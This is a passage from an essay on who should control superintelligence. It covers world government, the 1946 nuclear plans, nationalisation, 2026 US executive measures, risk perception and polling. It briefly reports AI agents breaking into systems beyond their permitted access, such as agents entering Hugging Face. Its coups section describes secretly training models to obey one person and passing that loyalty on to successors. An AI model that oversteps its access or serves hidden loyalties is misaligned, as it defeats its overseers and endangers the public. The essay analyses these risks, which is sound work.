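More warned in 2000 that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control. The economist Bryan Caplan developed this fear much further in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could rule the whole world for a thousand years or more.

In an Econlib preview of the chapter (2005), Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan thinks such regimes had two main weaknesses. Their leaders died, and the successors often lacked the same zeal. The regimes also had to coexist with freer and richer countries, which could defeat them in war or show their people that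 life was better elsewhere. Longer lives for dictators and better loyalty screening could remove the first weakness, and a world government would remove the second.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate that a lasting world totalitarian government has a 5 per cent chance of emerging in the next thousand years. In his chapter, he puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. He therefore thinks that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could easily cause a worse catastrophe.

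Caplan says these figures are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. If humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and a world government would halve it, the total risk over a thousand years would fall from 63 to 39 per cent, a drop of 24 percentage points. By Caplan's figures, the same government would add about 25 points to the risk of lasting tyranny. Whether such a government would be worthwhile depends on whether a thousand years of tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and a small change in either guess could reverse the answer.

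The law professor Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* that people could not escape a bad world government by moving elsewhere, as they can when a single country is badly governed. On the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he puts the chance that a world government would turn totalitarian within a century or two at far less than 50 per cent, but thinks even a small chance matters because the result would be terrible. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, replies that people who dwell on the risks of government forget that anarchy has risks too.

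Bostrom wants a body narrower than a general world government, one that can prevent the few actions that would devastate civilisation but need not make states cooperate on anything else. To do this reliably, it would have to be able to overrule any state, and whoever ran it would have a lot of influence over which actions counted. The better an institution can enforce a ban on superintelligence, the more it resembles what Caplan fears. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, is much less frightening because it has no army, but for the same reason it could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

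### Who should own the atom

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, while Congress gave ownership of the American ones to a national agency.

The international proposal began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Its panel of advisers, led by David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March. The panel did not think inspectors could control plants that belonged to nations. A plant that enriches uranium for electricity can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The panel proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and license countries to do safer work. No country would then have an innocent reason to enrich uranium, so the discovery of a national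 enrichment plant would be sufficient warning. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory.

The same reasoning could work for AI. If one international body did all frontier training, inspectors who found a large secret training run would not have to decide whether the model was superintelligent or what it was for.

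President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no great power could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

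The Baruch Plan failed mainly because each side would have had to trust the other first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Americans would not give up their bombs for a promise. They also tested two of them in the Pacific in July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since his scientists were already working on a bomb. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the American bomb favoured international control, but by then they had little influence.

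The national plan became law on 1 August 1946, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. A civilian commission led by Lilienthal then took over the bomb programme from the army. A special committee of Congress supervised the commission, and information about making bombs was secret by default, no matter who discovered it.

The act kept private companies out of the bomb business and gave civilians formal charge of it, but it did not slow the race between states. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Britain had helped build the first American bombs, but the act cut it off from further information, so it built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The American stockpile grew from about nine weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

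### A government project for superintelligence

People have proposed government AI projects for different reasons. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps their lives, and wants the government to take it away from its rich owners. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which recommends giving the owners only "$20 and bus fare".

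American law would make nationalising the AI companies difficult. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over the AI companies would probably need a new law and a very large budget.

The first argument for a government project is security. A state can vet staff, guard buildings and catch foreign spies much better than a company can. Soviet agents got inside the Manhattan Project despite the army's precautions, though Bostrom cites an estimate that without the spying the Soviet bomb would have come only a year or two later. Security would matter more for AI than it did for the bomb, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, not just instructions for making it.

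A government project would also answer to voters, who can remove a president but not the head of a private company. However, voters cannot easily judge a secret project. Even Truman, who had been vice-president for nearly three months, learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president.

The best argument for a single national project is that it would end the race between domestic companies. If the leading American developer is two months ahead of the next one and six months ahead of China, it can pause for only two months before it loses its lead, while a single American project could pause for six. A single project would also reduce the number of teams that could launch an unsafe system by mistake from several to one.

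The argument that a single government project would lengthen the lead over China assumes that China would not speed up in response, but it might well do so. A government would find it harder to dismiss a secret project run by a rival's security agencies than a private company's commercial product. If the project's managers misjudged a danger, no competitor would have a comparable system on which to discover the mistake, and secrecy would keep out journalists and most outside researchers. The managers also might not use the longer lead for safety if the president mainly wanted to win.

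Adam Thierer makes the broader objection, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that every revolution in communications has brought calls for central management or state ownership, always on similar grounds. This history is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence because earlier communications technologies could not act on their own.

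Partial ownership might avoid some of these problems. Kim, in *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, draws on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that Lilienthal ran before he turned to atomic energy. Congress had rejected Henry Ford's bid for a government dam on the Tennessee River, and the authority later used the dam to supply cheap electricity. Kim describes proposals for public control of some computing capacity and for "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk. China already has a similar arrangement with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of a major ByteDance subsidiary and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. A golden share costs far less than nationalisation and leaves competing developers in place, but a government could also use it to make a company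 censor its models.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and that these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces did not carry out the coup leaders' plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

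Davidson and his co-authors think AI could weaken this protection in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Somebody could secretly train a model to serve one person. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep for themselves AI that was better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking.

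*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its own research, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways they could do it. They could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, build a private force, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on their power.

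Nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup, so the argument relies on the history of ordinary coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A private robot army still looks far off, but an elected leader would need much less hardware. AI that could draft orders, monitor officials and replace those who resigned might be enough.

This work raises problems for both private and state ownership. A chief executive could misuse a model that only the company had, which gives people who distrust the AI companies a good reason to restrain them. But a national project would give exclusive access to a president who already commands the army and the police.

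### American control by December 2026

By December 2026 the United States owned none of the leading AI companies, and Congress had not required them to get a licence. The executive branch had nevertheless gained a good deal of influence over them.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make AI developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump dropped this requirement. His June 2026 order only asks for early access to models and gives the government no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In a memo reported a few days later, Trump told security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect frontier models and data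 centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

On 12 June the government went much further, using export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, three days after their launch (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor, that other companies' models could do the same things, and that the official letter did not explain the concern in detail (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The government had stopped a leading model within hours, without a new law or a public hearing.

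In July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest AI models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

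The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. One official said the government could threaten to make Nvidia shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, but Trump said he had personally persuaded the board to bring Huang back.

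The autumn's formal measures were milder. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" puts no duties on companies, though it told officials to draft a new legal definition, which could change what existing laws cover if Congress adopted it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies that had signed the voluntary accord promised minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

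Private requests from officials fall far short of nationalisation, but in one respect they are harder to check than a licensing law. A company could challenge the law's tests in court, but if it gives in to a private request, the courts have nothing to review and the public may never learn what officials asked for. China's government has more explicit powers, and since August 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch.

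### How many people would have to cooperate

The danger of abuse depends partly on how many people would have to help with it and who would still be able to resist.

| Who controls superintelligence | Who might abuse it | Whose help they would need today | Who could still resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | An executive or a few engineers | Staff with access to the model | The state, rival companies and other countries |
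| One national project | A president or the project's leaders | Engineers, officials and soldiers | Courts, voters and other countries |
| An international body | Its leaders or a group of governments | Officials and forces from several countries | Member states that kept forces of their own |

Suppose an abuse of power needs the help of 100 people, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all obey is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If AI did the work of all but three, the chance would be 73 per cent. Real people influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but the example shows how much protection against such abuse a country could lose by automating its army and civil service.

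An international body would be the hardest to misuse at first, because people from several countries would have to agree to the misuse, but if they did agree, it would also be the hardest to remove. A private company would be easier to misuse, since a few engineers might be enough, but more powerful institutions could then act against it unless its AI had already become stronger than they were.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Supporters of state control can add civilian management and a congressional committee with access to secrets, the checks of 1946. Bostrom's requirement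 that several parties consent would prevent one country from using an international body alone.

Some of these safeguards conflict with a single national project. A government that owns the only frontier developer cannot buy from several independent suppliers, and it would be auditing itself for secret loyalties. It could divide the work between rival laboratories, as the United States did in 1952, when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. That would restore some independent checking but also bring back part of the race that the project was supposed to end.

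## Why public perception matters to the state

A government is unlikely to own, license or ban a technology unless its officials think the technology matters. What people believe about AI could determine whether officials take an interest at all, make them respond to fear more than to risk, give them a reason to manage opinion, and allow them to take control.

### When officials take notice

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because nearly everyone thought there was no prospect of superintelligence soon. If prestigious scientists came to believe that it might be close, he thought the major agencies would probably start monitoring the researchers on such projects, and a state could promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political leaders also took the danger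 seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work.

In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan calls this passage politically naive, mainly because Bostrom assumes that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security state. Carrigan has a point, because Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks had shown that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data from Google, Facebook and other companies. A government that can already get what it wants from a company has less reason to nationalise it. But an agency can collect a company's data without asking what its researchers are building, so Bostrom may still have been right that agencies were overlooking AI.

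The atomic bomb gives his idea some support. A famous scientist got the government's attention, though it took technical evidence to get much funding. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first research grant was only $6,000. He approved a serious effort in October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready within a few years.

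Bostrom's prediction about monitoring has held up fairly well, though monitoring is easier than he expected because leading models now need data centres, rather than "only a personal computer" as he wrote. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that, under the June 2026 order, the NSA and two other bodies are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The director of national intelligence also leads the new Super Intelligence Force. But Defense One describes the June order as focused on cybersecurity, so the agencies may have become interested in AI because it could hack, without having any view about superintelligence.

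Neither nationalisation nor a ban has followed, partly because people in the government disagree about the danger. Common Dreams reports that after the midterms Sanders called for a ban, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Trump has called such warnings a hoax. Bostrom's conditions are therefore met for some politicians but not for Trump, who controls the agencies.

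### Fear and risk

Officials who do take notice may respond to how frightening a technology is rather than how dangerous it is. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to face them. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences between hazards. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair, while unfamiliarity was high for those that were new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict government regulation of it.

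Nuclear power scored very high on both. In one survey, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. The other two groups estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the 30 in an ordinary year, but they expected it to kill far more people in a disastrous year.

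In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explained how such a fear can grow. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, so a danger that others keep mentioning seems more likely. They also assume that others know something they don't, and some keep their doubts to themselves to avoid looking callous. Each person who repeats the fear makes it more believable to the next. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade and thought activists, journalists and politicians sometimes start one on purpose.

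Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a local factory is poisonous, and five neighbours tell you they are worried. Each would be twice as likely to worry if the factory were poisonous than if it were safe. If all five reached their opinions independently, your estimate should rise to 78 per cent. If four are only repeating the first, it should rise to 18 per cent. In a cascade, people react to repeated opinions as if they were independent evidence.

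The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is often cited as a case in which public fear exceeded the actual risk. A reactor partly melted down 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident. The radiation killed nobody at the time, and people nearby received a smaller dose, on average, than from a chest X-ray. For almost 30 years afterwards, American utilities ordered no reactors that they later completed. But they had begun cancelling reactors well before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

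Germany is better evidence that governments respond to fear. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, it shut eight of them within months and decided to close the rest by the end of 2022. The risk of a tsunami hitting the German reactors had not increased. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost electricity. Merkel said Fukushima had changed her view of the risk. That may be true, but her party also faced a state election two weeks after the accident, and lost it.

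The public's fear may still make sense. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them. Slovic disagreed with some of Starr's methods but also thought ordinary people care about things that death counts leave out, such as consent, fairness and harm to future generations. These are reasonable concerns. Ranking risks by deaths per year would also be useless for superintelligence, because the risk would count as zero until a catastrophe killed everyone.

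In a September 2026 CNN/SSRS poll, 88 per cent of Americans said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. Superintelligence would probably score very high on both of Slovic's measures. Yet this widespread worry has not led to a binding federal law, so a government that wants the technology badly enough can resist public fear, at least for a while.

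At the United Nations that month, Trump in effect accused people who fear AI of being caught in a cascade, saying they were the same people who had claimed that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. But a belief can spread through a cascade and still be true, and confidence in AI can spread by repetition too. It is more useful to ask how much independent evidence there is. Outside investigators have confirmed that AI agents sometimes break into systems they were supposed to leave alone. Nobody has comparable evidence about extinction, so if most of the people worried about it rely on the same few experts, their numbers add less to the case than they seem to.

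### The Atomic Energy Commission

Governments also try to change what people fear. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a strong reason to do this because it made and tested nuclear weapons and, from 1954, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He seems to have sincerely hoped that this would slow the arms race. The speech also gave people something hopeful to associate with the atom while the United States was rapidly building more bombs. Earlier that year, according to the diary of Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Eisenhower had suggested leaving the word "thermonuclear" out of press releases and keeping the public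 confused about the difference between fission and fusion.

In March 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and on 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. The commission announced that the islanders had no burns and were well, but many later developed burns and lost hair. The commission took almost a year to publish a proper account of how far the fallout could spread. In 1957 it gave people living near its Nevada test site a booklet advising them not to worry about fallout. The National Cancer Institute estimated 40 years later that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests could cause 10,000 to 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

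Some of this secrecy had a military purpose, since samples of fallout can reveal how a bomb works. But in a 1947 memo on medical experiments with radiation, a commission official told staff not to release documents that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". By 1965 a study for the commission had found that a severe accident at a civilian reactor might kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the results, and the public did not see them until 1973.

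These efforts worked only for a time. From the late 1950s, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and showed that the teeth contained more and more radioactive strontium from bomb tests. Public concern helped produce the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission and give regulation to a separate agency, partly because people no longer trusted one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. A national superintelligence project would probably face the same conflict of interest, because the government would have to reassure people about a system it was trying to build.

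### Why Trump renamed AI

Trump has mostly cited accuracy and prestige as reasons for replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) quotes him telling the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* reports that a few days earlier he had asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence, calling the old name "inaccurate, and very ineloquent". He later likened the word "artificial" to "fake news".

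The order he signed on 29 September gives a similar explanation. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes today's systems as far beyond what people imagined when the field got its name, and calls for government language to reflect the "limitless opportunities" they create. A White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* adds that "artificial" wrongly implies mere imitation or automation. So there is good evidence that Trump wanted to promote the technology. He told the United Nations in the same speech, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

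Many journalists think Trump also wanted to calm the public. Hindustan Times writes that the change is meant to shift negative perceptions of AI, and Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes it as part of an effort to shift the narrative. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) quotes Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, who says the White House fears that the backlash could slow economic growth and hand technological dominance to China. The timing is consistent with this, since people were protesting against data centres, AI companies were calling for a slower pace, and Walker reports that Trump's advisers had warned him that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms.

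This is all circumstantial, however. Trump had already suggested "supreme intelligence" in late 2025, before the alarm of the following September, and said then that the decision belonged to industry leaders, according to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă*. "Super intelligence" is also a strange name for reassuring people, since AI that surpasses human intelligence is exactly what Americans fear, as CNN's data analyst, Harry Enten, pointed out. Trump may have wanted to calm people and chosen badly, but no published document shows that this was his motive, whereas the 1947 memo states the Atomic Energy Commission's motive outright.

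Names can affect what people believe. In an experiment by Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz published in 2011, 60 per cent of American Republicans agreed that "climate change" was happening, but only 44 per cent agreed when asked about "global warming". Trump's new name has not caught on so far. Enten found that over the previous month people in all 50 states had searched for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence".

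Trump has also moved from persuasion towards pressure. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", as Arnold & Porter report. He has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

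Calling AI "Super Intelligence" could make a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss, whatever Trump intended. If the government uses the term for every chatbot, a proposal to ban superintelligence may sound like a proposal to ban chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that the name could be confused with the scientific term. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, suggested a different problem, that developers have a strong interest in a name that makes their products sound more powerful. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes him calling the name "just marketing".

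### Who tells the public about accidents

Public opinion of AI also depends on which accidents people hear about. In 2026 Americans learned of the main ones largely from companies. OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its models' unauthorised access in a share prospectus. Britain's AI Security Institute has published some of its own test results. The US government has been less open. The NSA keeps its benchmark for frontier models secret, and heise online reports that the agency will inform developers and researchers of its findings only "as appropriate".

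The Atomic Energy Commission hid some of its bad news. There is no public evidence that the US government has hidden a serious AI accident, but outsiders would find it hard to know if it had. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but federal law does not yet require companies to report such accidents, and federal officials can keep what they learn to themselves. A duty to publish incident reports, perhaps with a delay for security flaws, would help people judge whether their fear was justified.

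### What the polls show

A government that wants to restrict AI can claim to be doing what people want. The most common evidence for this is a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute ran between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Roussel and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of broad support for a moratorium. The margin of error is only about two percentage points, so the poll's wording is a bigger concern than its sample size.

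The 64 per cent includes people who want a conditional pause and people who want a permanent ban. The phrase "proven safe" also makes the cautious answer attractive, because few people will say they want something unsafe. Someone who agreed might answer differently if the question mentioned that waiting could delay new medicines or let China develop superintelligence first. The institute's campaign for a prohibition is a reason for other pollsters to test the result with different questions, though it does not make the poll wrong.

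Other polls have asked about quite different things:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI will cause human extinction | 43% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or never | 64% |
| CNN/SSRS, September 2026 | Worried about AI becoming smarter than humans | 88% |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Prefer stricter guardrails for AI | 71% |
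| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Would oppose a new data centre in their community | 73% |

Roussel and colleagues report the YouGov figure, The Daily Beast reports the CNN/SSRS figure, and Hindustan Times reports the two Quinnipiac figures. The news reports give neither the exact questions nor the number of people who answered, so small differences between these results mean little. Twice as many people worried about AI becoming smarter than humans in 2026 as were concerned about extinction in 2023. Some of the increase may be a real change of opinion, but a person can worry about smarter machines because of jobs without expecting anyone to die. Roussel and colleagues also report that about 60 per cent of people supported the six-month pause in 2023, more than the 43 per cent who were concerned about extinction, so some supporters must have had other reasons.

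A small change in a poll's wording can greatly change its results. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and 62 per cent said no. He asked others whether it should "forbid" them, and 46 per cent said yes. The questions mean almost the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. A poll that asks whether governments should allow superintelligence may therefore find much more support for a ban than one that asks whether they should forbid it.

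Trump's renaming also makes polls harder to interpret. In a Townhall article, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute cites a September 2026 poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. He does not name the pollster or give the question, and he uses "SI" for AI in general, so readers cannot tell whether respondents wanted to stop a future machine or today's chatbots. Pollsters will now need to define superintelligence when they ask about it.

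### Whether people vote on it

People may support a policy without caring much about it. In April 2013, polls found around 90 per cent support for background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the US Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Many of the bill's opponents cared more about guns than its supporters did.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose that 640 of every 1,000 voters want a halt and 360 do not. Suppose also that only 3 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 10 per cent of the opponents, some of whom might have jobs or savings in the industry. A politician who backed the halt would gain about 19 votes and lose 36.

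When Gallup asked Americans in 2024 and 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI. It clearly mattered more in 2026. The Straits Times even says that voters made their unfavourable view of AI clear in the midterms. However, a politician could satisfy many of the people who voted to restrict local data centres without restricting AI research, by moving a planned site or making its owner pay for its electricity.

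Polls about halting AI also leave open who should have the power to halt it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would require "strong public buy-in" before development could resume, but a government would need a different kind of public support to run the halt. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that only 30 per cent of Americans approved of how Trump was handling AI. Many people who want AI stopped may therefore be unwilling to give the present government much more control over it.
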